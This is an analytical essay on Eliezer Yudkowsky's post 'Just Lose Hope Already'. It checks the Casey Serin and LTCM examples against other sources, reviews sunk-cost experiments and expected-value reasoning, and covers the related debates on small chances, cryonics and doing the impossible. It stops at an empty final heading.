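# "Just Lose Hope Already": Eliezer Yudkowsky on Abandoning Failing Projects

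## What the post says and what happened in its two cases

*Just Lose Hope Already* is a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, about the value of giving up on failing projects. He published it on 25 February 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In 2000, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post is now part of the Sequences, his collected essays on forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions, which he mostly wrote between 2006 and 2009.

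The post is about 300 words long and opens with Casey Serin, a 24-year-old web programmer who owed banks $2.2 million. By Yudkowsky's account, Serin had no experience in real estate, lied on mortgage applications to buy eight houses at once, borrowed more than the houses cost, and spent the difference on living expenses and real-estate seminars. Yudkowsky says the sad part is that Serin carried on, not that he was in debt. Serin would not declare bankruptcy or get a job, kept paying for seminars, and tried to take out a mortgage on a ninth house.

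Yudkowsky's other example is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, or private investment pool for institutions and the wealthy. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, but by Yudkowsky's account they made the same mistake as the young man who was out of his depth. He says the fund made giant profits for three years from small mispricings in financial markets. Then other people learned the trick and the mispricings shrank. The partners, "addicted to 40% annual returns", borrowed more and more to exploit what was left, and lost nearly everything.

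Yudkowsky thinks the general study of rationality can help people succeed in different professions. Each has its own skills and rules, so being smart differs from field to field, but he thinks that not being stupid is much the same everywhere. He writes that keeping little mistakes from turning into big ones is nearly the same art in hedge funds as in romance, and that one of the keys is "Be ready to admit you lost."

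Yudkowsky never mentions sunk costs (money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover), and he gives no test for when to stop. Readers noticed both omissions in 2011, when the community site LessWrong went back through the Sequences one post at a time. In the discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Just Lose Hope Already*, one reader wished he had used the story to explain the sunk cost fallacy. Another asked for "some kind of practical gauge", since people recognize the failing much more easily in others than in themselves. That reader's own suggestions were rough, such as dropping a plan if you can't find ten people who like it. Without a test, the argument depends mostly on the two cases, so it matters whether they happened as Yudkowsky tells them.

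### Casey Serin

Serin was less of a beginner than Yudkowsky suggests. In September 2006 he told Kelly Bennett of Voice of San Diego (2006), a local news site, that he had bought a condo at 19 and sold it in 2003 for a profit of about $30,000. In *Loose Credit Standards Boost Real Estate Woes* (2006), a report for NPR, Chris Arnold says Serin made about $30,000 after closing costs on a different property, a Sacramento house he bought for $320,000 and sold a month later for $360,000. There may have been two sales, or one of the reporters may have misunderstood him. Either way, Serin had made quick money from property before he lost any, and he told Voice of San Diego that the rising market was the main reason.

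Between October 2005 and May 2006, Serin bought eight houses in California, New Mexico, Texas and Utah with no money down, and quit his job during that time. He used "stated-income" loans, for which the lender takes the borrower's word about earnings. *Making money by driving readers nuts* (2007), a newspaper column by Frank Sennett, reports that Serin later admitted on his blog to inflating his income. He also told lenders that he would live in each of the houses, which made the loans easier to get. Because he applied in four states within days, no bank could see the loans the others were about to make. Then the market stalled. By the autumn of 2006 he owed $2.2 million, most of it backed by the houses, and he put his net worth at roughly minus $600,000.

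Some of what Serin did fits very well with a refusal to accept defeat. In late 2006, already deep in debt, he borrowed $16,000 for a week-long seminar on "creative financing". He also applied for the ninth mortgage, but the lender turned him down after discovering IAmFacingForeclosure.com, the blog about his troubles that he had started that September. In a blog entry from about 20 February 2007, days before Yudkowsky's post, Serin describes asking lawyers whether he could borrow through a corporation to refinance his debts and pay for future deals (*Attorneys Say Corporate Credit is OK, Need a Plan*, 2007). The entry comes from an anonymous website that copied the blog, so it is a weak source.

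However, Arnold reported in October 2006 that Serin was trying to bail out, was down to five houses and was considering bankruptcy. Four months later, Yudkowsky wrote that Serin refused to declare it. *Too Late to Stop Foreclosure with Short Sale, Deficiency Judgment?* (2007), another entry in the anonymous copy, reports that Serin tried to get a lender to accept a short sale (a sale for less than the debt on the house) on 13 February 2007, the day before the foreclosure auction. The lender told him there was no time left to approve it.

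So he had given up on the houses, or was trying to, but he had not given up on making a living from real estate. Yudkowsky's phrase "does not accept defeat" doesn't distinguish between the two. Serin may also have had a reason other than hope for being reluctant to declare bankruptcy, since he had announced on the blog that he meant to repay "every dirty penny". The seminar and the ninth application are harder to excuse, because they suggest that he expected the next deal to pay for the earlier ones.

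By the end of April 2007 Serin had lost his last house to foreclosure. He closed the blog on 31 May and, as Sennett reported, revived it the following week. In July, about five months after Yudkowsky used him as an example of someone who wouldn't admit he had lost, Serin did admit it, announcing that he would shut the blog and look for a regular job.

Serin's case is a fair example of the attitude Yudkowsky has in mind, but a much weaker example of how refusing to quit turns a little mistake into a big one. Serin took on nearly all of the debt during the eight months of buying, when he had already made a profitable sale and had no defeat to admit. The $16,000 seminar came to less than 1 percent of what he owed. Delay must have cost him more in missed payments and falling prices, but admitting defeat in late 2006 would have come too late to prevent most of the damage. Caution about the third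 or fourth house would have prevented it, but that is a different skill from being ready to admit defeat.

### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had run a celebrated trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's chapter *Arbitrage* (2006), based partly on interviews with the partners and their rivals, explains how the fund made its money. It looked for two assets that were nearly the same but had slightly different prices. For example, a newly issued 30-year US government bond is easier to sell than one issued a little earlier, so investors pay a bit extra for it. That extra should disappear once the bond is no longer new. A trader can buy the older bond, borrow the newer one and sell it, and wait for the two prices to meet. If interest rates change in the meantime, the prices of both bonds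 move together and the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other, so the trader's profit depends only on the gap between the two prices.

The difference in yield between those two bonds was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the trade is worthwhile only with a lot of borrowed money. In one trade that MacKenzie describes, the fund held a position of $5 billion while committing only $100–125 million of its own capital. It earned $35 million in eight months or less, which is 0.7 percent of the whole position but 28 to 35 percent of the fund's own money.

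Yudkowsky gives the fund's equity (the money belonging to its owners) as $4.72 billion and its borrowing as $124.5 billion, so the fund owed about $26 for every dollar of its own. At that ratio, a fall of less than 4 percent in the value of its assets would wipe the owners out. His third figure, $1.25 trillion in derivatives, is mostly the notional amount of the fund's swaps, which are contracts to exchange interest payments calculated on a sum that never changes hands. The figure therefore sounds worse than it was.

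His story of how the fund came to that ratio is wrong in an important detail. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, found that the fund raised its leverage by shrinking its capital, not by enlarging its positions. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36 percent to $4.8 billion, and it apparently kept its positions at the same scale. If assets were $129 billion, the sum of Yudkowsky's two figures, the ratio of assets to capital rose from about 17 to about 27. A ratio of 27 was not outlandish, since MacKenzie notes that it was the average for the five biggest investment banks at the end of 1998.

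Yudkowsky is right that the opportunities were drying up, although the decline began before 1998. Investors earned 42.8 percent after fees in 1995 and 40.8 percent in 1996, but only 17.1 percent in 1997.

LTCM's trouble started in July 1998, when Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its American arbitrage desk, which held many of the same positions, and quickly sold them off. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued the currency. Frightened investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had sold short. The price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow got wider. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone and $1.8 billion over the month, which left it with $2.3 billion in capital. Its assets still exceeded $125 billion, so its leverage had roughly doubled, to about 54 to 1, mostly because its capital had shrunk.

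On 2 September Meriwether wrote to the investors, reported the loss and invited them to put in more money. He described the opportunities as "among the best that LTCM has ever seen". The reasoning behind the letter was respectable, although the letter looks more like a refusal to lose hope than anything else in the story. One of the fund's bets concerned Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided a single stream of income in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio implied, and LTCM bet that the premium would shrink. During the crisis it rose above 17 percent at times. It vanished in the spring of 2001, and anyone who had been able to hold on until then would have made a good profit.

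LTCM could not wait out its losses. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and it fed rumors that the fund was about to collapse. The banks on the other side of its trades wanted as much collateral as they could get before the fund collapsed, so they valued the contracts on worst-case assumptions. This cost the fund about $1 billion on stock-index options alone. MacKenzie likens it to a run on a bank. The partners tried to reduce the fund's positions, but the Working Group found that the size of the positions made this hard, and every sale in such a market risked a further loss.

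The rescue came on 23 September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided the rooms and encouraged the fund's main creditors to find a solution among themselves. A rival offer to buy the portfolio fell through that day. Fourteen firms then agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund and control of its operations. They did so out of self-interest, because LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion. The old investors and partners kept about $400 million, a tenth of what they had recently owned. The new owners had wound down the portfolio by December 1999.

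Scholars disagree about the cause. MacKenzie rejects the idea that the partners gambled recklessly. They considered themselves conservative and had built margins of safety into their risk model. Their bets had been almost uncorrelated in past data (0.1 or less), and they assumed a correlation of 0.3 to be careful, but in the crisis it rose to about 0.7. He argues that so many firms had copied the fund's trades that, when some of them sold, prices moved against the rest and forced more selling. For evidence, he compares markets where LTCM had bets with similar markets where it had none. The fund had sold long-term options on the main American and European stock indices but not on Japan's. The volatility implied by option prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points on the indices where it was exposed, and by 4.7 on the Japanese one. This is good evidence for crowding, although the price data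 came from Meriwether's next firm, which had a reputation to repair.

Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives*, are much less forgiving and closer to Yudkowsky, blaming over-betting. They illustrate this with a gamble that wins $2 with probability 0.4 and loses $1 with probability 0.6, for an average gain of 20 cents per dollar staked. A player who stakes a tenth of his money every round will grow it fastest in the long run. If he stakes three tenths instead, his money will shrink by about 2.6 percent in a typical round, because the losses compound. On this view, LTCM had good bets but made them far too large. Lleo and Ziemba call the return of the $2.7 billion "a huge mistake" because the cash could have absorbed the losses of 1998, and they attribute the decision to greed. They concede that the partners might have used the money for still riskier trades.

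The two accounts are compatible. Leverage made the fund fragile, and the crowd of imitators made a bad month fatal. Neither account makes refusal to admit defeat the main cause. Yudkowsky's reading still applies to the partners' decision at the end of 1997, when they could have accepted that the years of 40 percent returns were over but chose to chase high returns with less capital to absorb losses. They were still making money then, so they were refusing to accept lower returns, not defeat. By September 1998, admitting the loss would have meant selling at ruinous prices. The lesson fits some of the fund's rivals better. A large British bank, whose managers disliked the losses on one of these popular trades, was among the first to get out. Its sales hurt everyone who stayed, including LTCM, but spared the bank any later losses on the trade.

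### Whether the cases show irrationality

A reader in the 2011 thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Just Lose Hope Already*, objected that neither Serin nor the LTCM partners had clearly acted against their own interests. A venture can lose an enormous amount overall and still benefit the person who ran it, if his gains exceed his share of the losses. The reader thought it "childishly naive" to suppose that Merton and Scholes had anything to learn from a lecture on the subject.

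The objection works better for Serin than for the fund. With a net worth of minus $600,000, he had little left for creditors to take, so another loan cost him less than it might cost the lender, and he would have kept the profit from a lucky deal. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and it may be unfair to the banks without being foolish. The partners of LTCM had far more to lose than Serin, and more than almost anyone else, if they were wrong. According to Lleo and Ziemba, the collapse wiped out most of their accumulated fees, and some of them went bankrupt over $100 million they had personally borrowed to invest in the fund. A ruinous result does not prove that the decision was bad when they made it, and four profitable years had given them evidence that their methods worked. But they could have kept the $2.7 billion as a reserve and accepted a lower return.

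## Sunk costs and other reasons people carry on

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought that sunk costs, such as the $16,000 Serin paid for his seminar, explained why people like him carry on. The standard rule in economics is to ignore such costs, since nothing can recover them, and compare only the future costs and benefits of each option. When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison uses expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose finishing a project would cost another $30,000 and give an even chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $25,000, so the owner should stop, whether he has spent $1,000 so far or $1 million.

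When people put more into a failing course of action after getting bad news about it, psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Reluctance to waste a sunk cost is one possible cause. But people may also carry on because they have learned something useful from their failures, because quitting would embarrass them, or because someone else will bear the loss if they fail again. The advice "Be ready to admit you lost" suits some of these people better than others.

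### What the experiments found

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports some of the best-known evidence that people break the standard rule. In one experiment, 61 students imagined they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. Both trips were on the same weekend, and they could not return or sell either ticket. The $150 was gone whichever trip they took, yet 33 of the 61 chose Michigan.

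Arkes and Blumer then tested the sunk cost effect with real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater paid the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, assigned at random. The researchers left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the other 54. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

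This evidence is weak. The early difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Friedman and colleagues, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, complained that Arkes and Blumer did not explain why they split the season in half or report whether the result held for the whole season. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) adds that a higher price may have led people to expect better plays.

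Their own experiment avoided that problem. They told 1,806 people online that a ticket to a paid counting task would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. They revealed the actual price, set at random, only after people had bought the ticket. Paying $2 more kept people at the task about 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of just under 14 minutes. In a second experiment, covering 11,328 YouTube videos, they varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. If people hate to waste the time they have spent waiting, a longer wait should make them watch more of the video. They found no overall effect, largely because more viewers gave up during the long advertisements and never saw the video.

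People seem much more stubborn about imaginary projects. Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just started selling a better one. Forty-one students said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. When the company had spent nothing on the plane, only 10 of 60 students said they would spend its last $1 million on building one. In another version of the experiment, students told that they had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those told that they had not. So some students may have carried on because they didn't think the project was failing.

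Arkes and Blumer explain the sunk cost effect partly with prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. A person who is already far behind therefore doesn't much mind losing a little more, but would be very pleased to win some of the money back. Arkes and Blumer mention a 1956 finding that long shots at the racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind.

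In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on responsibility for a bad decision, business students made two imaginary investment decisions in a row. As Arkes and Blumer report, students who felt responsible for a first choice that had lost money then invested more in it than students whose first choice had done well. Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead put more money into the more promising projects. The atlas classes the other attempt, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, reports "partial support" for Staw.

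Other results are mixed. Wang and Keil (2005) pooled 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large effect, especially for information technology projects. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) found no standard sunk cost bias when participants decided whether to put more money into a project. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people in that experiment who had paid more at the start were, if anything, less committed. Field studies of water purifiers and mosquito nets in poor countries also found that people who paid more did not use the product more. Companies may be more prone to the bias than individuals. Guenzel (2020) concluded from a study of corporate investment that firms "systematically fail to ignore sunk costs", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*. Overall, the effect looks real but much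 smaller and less reliable than people often assume, at least when individuals are spending their own money or time.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) tested whether people who are undecided about quitting would be happier if they did. He invited people struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin on a website, and analyzed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up with a partner. Those who got heads, which usually meant making the change, were about 25 percentage points more likely to report having made it than those who got tails. For important decisions the gap was about 12 points.

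Because the coin toss was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects, so Levitt could attribute later differences in happiness to the changes the toss had prompted. For important decisions, people whose toss came up in favor of change were happier six months later. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) put the benefit of making such a change at about one standard deviation of reported happiness, a very large effect. If undecided people were judging well, they should have ended up about equally happy either way, so they had apparently been too slow to change.

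The results call for caution because most participants came through *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular-economics franchise, and only 8,159 surveys came back at six months. The coin also altered so few of the important decisions that Levitt had to multiply a small difference in happiness by about eight to estimate the effect of a change, which multiplies any error too. And the important changes included having a child and starting a business, which are not really cases of giving up. Still, the study is decent evidence that people who are already wondering whether to quit should lean toward quitting, though Serin, as Yudkowsky describes him, was not one of them.

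### When past spending is evidence

The standard rule is to ignore money already spent when deciding whether to continue, though one can still learn from what happened when one spent it. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let sunk costs affect a decision, because they carry information, because quitting can damage a reputation, or because money and time are limited. For example, someone with little time left has less chance to recoup what it takes to learn a new project, and so has more reason to stay with the old one.

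Their argument about information depends on the hazard, the chance that the next unit of effort will succeed given that all earlier units have failed. In a passage that Branwen quotes, they conclude that past spending is irrelevant to a firm's decision only when the hazard is "exactly constant". If someone searches ten drawers for a key that is in one of them, the hazard rises with each empty drawer. The first drawer has a 10 percent chance of holding the key, but after nine empty drawers the tenth is certain to hold it, so a long run of failures is a reason to go on.

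Failure is perhaps more often a bad sign. In a simple example, each try at a project costs 1 and success pays 20. The project is either workable, with a 20 percent chance of success on every try, or impossible. At the start, the two are equally likely. Out of 200 such projects, 100 will be workable and 100 impossible. On the first try, 80 of the workable projects and all the impossible ones will fail. After one failure, the chance that the project is workable is therefore 80 out of 180, or 44 percent. The same calculation gives the later rows.

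| Failures so far | Chance that the project is workable | Expected return on the next try, which costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 44% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.35 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.16 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.99 |

Another try is still worth the money after four failures but not after five. A sixth failure would only make the prospects worse, so it makes sense to stop after the fifth. Someone can work this out before starting and adopt it as a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for abandoning the project. If he follows the rule, he will still lose 5 and get nothing about two times in three. He has done nothing wrong, because the plan as a whole has an expected profit of about 2.5. If he had known from the start that every try had a 20 percent chance, each try would be worth 4 however many had failed, and he should keep trying as long as he could afford to.

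One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a simpler test: if, knowing what you know now, you would never have tried, you should probably stop. This test can be wrong when a project is partly finished. A ten-step job that costs $1 a step and pays $8 at the end isn't worth starting, because it costs $10 in all. But someone who has already done five steps can get $8 by spending another $5, so he should finish, even though starting was a mistake.

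A better test, which Branwen quotes from a comment on Overcoming Bias, is to pretend that you were teleported into your current situation. A stranger put in charge of the half-finished job would complete it. In the example of the repeated tries, he would need to know how many had failed, but he wouldn't feel he had to make up for them.

The ten-step job also weakens the evidence from the plane experiment. Arkes and Blumer compared a company that had spent $9 million with one that had spent nothing, but the first company was also 90 percent finished. Branwen lists several studies in which being nearly done mattered more than the amount spent. The students were probably still wrong, since a rival was selling a better plane, but they may have been misapplying a sensible rule about finishing projects that are nearly done.

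Branwen goes further and suggests that many apparent sunk-cost errors are part of a learning strategy. People tend to be too optimistic about new projects, so someone who always switched to whatever looked best would keep leaving work unfinished and would seldom find out what it was worth. Some stubbornness protects against this. If he is right, people will give up sooner when the feedback is clear, and he cites experiments in which they did. He also finds little evidence that the bias does individuals much harm. In one study, people's resistance to it correlated weakly, at 0.13, with how well they avoided bad outcomes such as bankruptcy or a lost driver's license.

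The theory can't explain every case, since nobody learns anything useful by going on the less enjoyable ski trip. A learning strategy also makes sense only while there is something left to learn, and it is doubtful that there was by the time Serin applied for a ninth mortgage.

Branwen thinks large organizations often persist for political reasons. The usual example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner on which the British and French governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars although it had no commercial future. He argues that at every stage, continuing served the interests of the politicians and officials in charge. Although the project was a bad deal for the two countries, the people involved weren't necessarily confused about sunk costs. He also mentions an unpublished 2001 paper that reportedly found firms more likely to cancel projects when their top managers leave. New managers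 may see the prospects more clearly, or they may just have no reason to protect a predecessor's project.

### When carrying on pays

Individuals can also profit from a bad project if someone else bears the losses, so gambling for resurrection may have made sense for Serin. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what harm doubling down would do to a man so deep in debt: "You'll have to declare bankruptcy twice as loudly?" The commenter had heard the same reasoning applied to companies whose owners have limited liability during a job interview with a trading firm.

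Suppose a borrower has assets of $1 million and debts of $1.2 million. He can make a bet with a 40 percent chance of gaining $300,000 and a 60 percent chance of losing $500,000. On average the bet loses $180,000, so nobody should take it with his own money.

But if the borrower can walk away from his debts, he ends up with nothing whether he stops now or bets and loses, because his creditors take whatever is left. If he wins, he can pay everyone and keep $0.1 million, so the bet is worth $0.04 million to him. His creditors lose $0.22 million on average, because they bear all of the extra loss but get only part of the gain.

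Real borrowers can seldom walk away so easily. Bankruptcy has costs, and a borrower who lied to his lenders may face prosecution. In this example, the borrower should turn down the bet if these consequences would leave him more than about $67,000 worse off after losing than if he stopped now. The commenter's argument is plausible for Serin but far from certain, because it depends on how he expected the law to treat him.

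Fear of losing face, which a reader raised in *[SEQ RERUN] Just Lose Hope Already*, can have a similar effect. A manager who cancels a project has to admit his mistake now, but if he continues, he can delay the admission and may never have to make it. The company usually pays for the extra work, so continuing can spare him embarrassment at little expense to himself. Arkes and Blumer think that people avoid admitting waste even to themselves, in which case avoiding the admission may bring no practical benefit.

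### Whom the advice can help

Yudkowsky's advice is most useful to people who would stop if they thought honestly about the future, but who carry on because they can't bear to call the money wasted. The money is already gone, so admitting the loss causes them only some discomfort. Even so, a general warning may not be enough. When Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, the students did no better than those who had never taken economics.

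The advice is less useful to people who don't believe they have lost, like the students who overrated their plane. They would do better to set a limit before becoming attached to the project. Branwen cites experiments in which explicit budgets, or a clear statement of the cost of continuing, made people less likely to keep spending on failing projects.

Someone gambling for resurrection may know that he has lost and be gambling for that reason. His lenders have to stop him, as a lender did when it refused Serin the ninth mortgage. When people carry on to save face, employers can help by punishing failure less harshly, or by letting someone who didn't start the project decide whether to continue it. Handing over the decision may not be enough, since Branwen notes that people sometimes escalate even when they are told that a previous manager made the original decision.

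## When a small chance of success is worth pursuing

The main objection to Yudkowsky's advice came from a commenter on *Just Lose Hope Already* whom he addresses as Doug. Doug argued that continuing leaves a small chance of success while giving up leaves none, and added, "Small is better than zero, am I right?" Yudkowsky replied that people tell him this when he asks why they buy lottery tickets. He couldn't think of a case in his experience where the argument had turned out to be a good idea, and thought it was typically "an excuse not to confront the flaws of a plan".

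The reply was a little unfair, because Doug went on to give something close to the correct test. He wrote that the comparison with zero matters only if failing is no worse than giving up, and that a person should give up when the expected value of continuing is lower than the value of quitting. Another commenter added that people tend to overlook that someone who quits can try something else, and that he has no chance of succeeding at it until he quits. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. With that included, the rule is to continue only if continuing has a higher expected value than the best alternative.

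Suppose someone can spend $10,000 on one of two projects. The first has a 2 percent chance of earning $1 million, so its expected return is $20,000 and its expected gain after costs is $10,000. The second has a 30 percent chance of earning $100,000, so its expected return is $30,000 and its expected gain is $20,000. The first project is better than leaving the money in the bank, but it is still the wrong choice because the second has a higher expected gain.

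The first project is also much more sensitive to mistakes in estimating the chance of success. If the true chance is one percentage point lower than the investor thinks, the first project loses its entire expected gain of $10,000, while the second loses $1,000 of its expected gain. Few people can tell a 2 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, and someone who badly wants a plan to work will probably guess too high.

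The consequences of failing matter too. A reader in the 2011 thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Just Lose Hope Already*, described a man who wanted to ask out a woman who was not interested in him. Her friends told him she would certainly say no. He answered, with an analogy to poker, that his chance was zero if he didn't try. They pointed out that he would look really stupid, which he had not taken into account.

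### Cases where the argument works

Yudkowsky said he knew of no good example, so other commenters looked for some. One, whom he calls Anne, suggested a patient dying of a usually fatal disease who can try an experimental treatment with a small chance of working. Yudkowsky replied that he had never encountered that situation in real life, and that the patient should sign up for cryonics instead. Another commenter asked what else the money for the treatment could buy. Both replies are about opportunity cost, and neither shows that Anne was wrong about a patient with no better option.

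A commenter called wedrifid claimed to have thought of three examples in ten seconds. When Yudkowsky asked for one, wedrifid described a recent hand of 500, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will win. Passing or making the ordinary bid would certainly have lost the game, so wedrifid bid to lose every trick, with a 10 percent chance of success. The other example was closer to home. Wedrifid had donated to Yudkowsky's own institute by the same reasoning, believing that its project was more or less impossible but that humanity had almost no chance of surviving without it. (The argument came back in 2022, in debates about whether AI alignment was hopeless.)

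In these examples the alternatives are worth almost nothing, so even a small chance of success is worth pursuing. The value at stake need not be money. *All of Doug_S.'s Comments + Replies* includes a puzzle by Doug S., who is probably the Doug of the original exchange. In the puzzle, a man with $500,000 owes a gangster $1 million and will be killed if he can't pay within a year. Betting everything on red at roulette loses money on average, but it gives him a little under an even chance of living. If he keeps the $500,000, he will die unless he finds another way to raise the rest.

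Another commenter, shokwave, tried to defend Yudkowsky's claim by distinguishing two meanings of "small". A poker player who needs one more card for a straight may have a 31 percent chance of getting it, and with two other players in the hand he should usually stay in. The chance of winning a lottery is far smaller. Yudkowsky probably meant tiny chances, since he was talking about lotteries, but Doug had said only "small". Even a tiny chance can pass the test if the prize is big enough. Doug S. asked whether people would buy a single $1 ticket with one chance in 250 million of winning $300 million. The ticket is worth $1.20 on average, so its expected profit is 20 cents. But someone who bought one every week would win about once in 4.8 million years. Nobody will live long enough to see that average, so it is doubtful whether it should guide a decision about anything more expensive than a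 ticket.

So Yudkowsky was wrong that the argument never works, but he was right to be suspicious of people who use it. "Small is better than zero" doesn't specify how small the chance is, so it sounds as convincing for one in a billion as for one in ten, and a person can repeat it after every setback as the chance shrinks. As a reader in the 2011 thread argued, every alternative can be futile, but people who believe this are more often rationalizing. Most people in Serin's position, for example, could get a job instead.

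Hoping for a very unlikely outcome can also crowd out better hopes. *The second book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of part of the Sequences, describes Yudkowsky's view that lotteries waste emotional energy as well as money, because without them people might daydream about things they could actually do.

### The dispute over cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a person's body or head at a very low temperature after death, in the hope that future technology will revive them. When Yudkowsky dismissed small chances, a commenter named David asked whether "small is better than zero" wasn't the argument for cryonics. Yudkowsky said it wasn't. He wrote that cryonics "should work by default" if our other beliefs about the universe are true and humanity survives the next century. He compared it to global warming, where we expect more carbon dioxide to warm the planet and someone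 who disagrees needs specific evidence.

In the same comment, however, he conceded that there was quite a large chance that at least one thing would go wrong. A reader in the 2011 thread made the distinction more clearly. Advanced technology may by default be able to revive a well-preserved brain, but that doesn't mean anyone will revive a particular customer. The company has to stay in business, the storage has to keep working, and someone in the future has to be both able and willing to do the job. If there were four such conditions, each with an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of meeting all four would be 24 percent. Another reader cited an estimate of 22.8 percent.

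Others put the chance much lower. One defender of cryonics wrote that it was six or seven orders of magnitude more likely to work than a lottery ticket. If the ticket's odds are one in 250 million, cryonics has a 0.4 to 4 percent chance of working. A commenter called soreff thought revival would require a narrow window of technological progress, because a society able to repair a damaged brain could probably also build replacements for human workers and taxpayers. Its governments and companies might then have little reason to value human life.

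The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), put his chance of physical revival at less than one in a billion. He disagrees partly about what counts as success, since he thinks even a perfect copy of him would not be him. *A survey of anti-cryonics writing* argues that skeptics often repeat claims about freezing damage that cryonics advocates have already answered. If so, the technical case for cryonics may be stronger than its critics admit, but better evidence about freezing would not answer Caplan's or soreff's objections.

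Doug's reasoning seems to apply to cryonics too. Whether to sign up for a 20 percent chance of success, or even a 2 percent chance, depends on what it costs, how much the customer would value a second life, and what else the money could do. In 2011, one of Yudkowsky's defenders said that supporters of cryonics make exactly this calculation. That is a good defense of cryonics, but it uses the method Doug had proposed.

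### "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!"

On 8 October 2008, about nineteen months after telling people to lose hope, Yudkowsky published *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, which sounds like the opposite advice. Much of his reasoning is in *On Doing the Impossible*, from two days earlier, where he says people use "impossible" in two ways. Sometimes they have a mathematical proof, or understand a subject well enough to rule something out, such as a perpetual motion machine made of gears. More often they mean that they can't see any way to do it. This second kind of impossibility depends on what a person knows, and it may go away after a few years of study.

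Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from his own career, and it is mixed. In 1998 he told a prospective funder that his plan for an AI would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought a small organization could make a start, and this led to the Singularity Institute. He now calls that strategy "entirely wrong". He also says that the total amount of work grew as he took on problems he had once written off. A problem can therefore start to look easier to someone because he has made progress or because he has misunderstood it, and he may not be able to tell which.

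The essay of 8 October is about the attitude such work requires. Yudkowsky thinks people should aim to solve the problem rather than to "try". Someone who only sets out to try can brainstorm for five minutes, reject all of his ideas and go home satisfied that he made an effort, with the problem still unsolved. But Yudkowsky does not want people to talk themselves into expecting success by adding even "one iota of credibility" to an honest estimate of their chances. A person who forgets why the problem looks impossible will grab the first bad solution he finds.

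People may not be able to do this. Gwern Branwen's essay *On Really Trying* quotes a Zen teacher, Yasutani, who tells a student that conviction creates determination and that anyone who thinks "maybe I can get it, maybe I can't" will fail. Branwen also quotes a joke by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski that programmers do things "because we thought they were going to be easy". If these remarks are right about human motivation, people who honestly estimate their chance of success at 2 percent will put in correspondingly little effort.

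*Should we give up hope when all hope seems lost* argues that it can be rational to ignore further evidence for a while, when the time and energy saved on deliberation would help. But someone who ignores it completely will never learn that he should give up, and if the goal is impossible he may waste his life on it. Yudkowsky's version is safer because the person keeps looking at the evidence, though it may be harder to follow.

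Yudkowsky does not recommend this kind of effort to most people and says to keep it for "very special occasions". He warns that it puts years of one's life at stake, and that readers who could not bear to lose those years should do something else. He says he stopped a series of his own wagers after losing two in a row because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. In *On Doing the Impossible*, he calls it ridiculous never to give up, and he links to the 2007 post when he says that learning when to lose hope is an important skill.

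### Whether the two essays conflict

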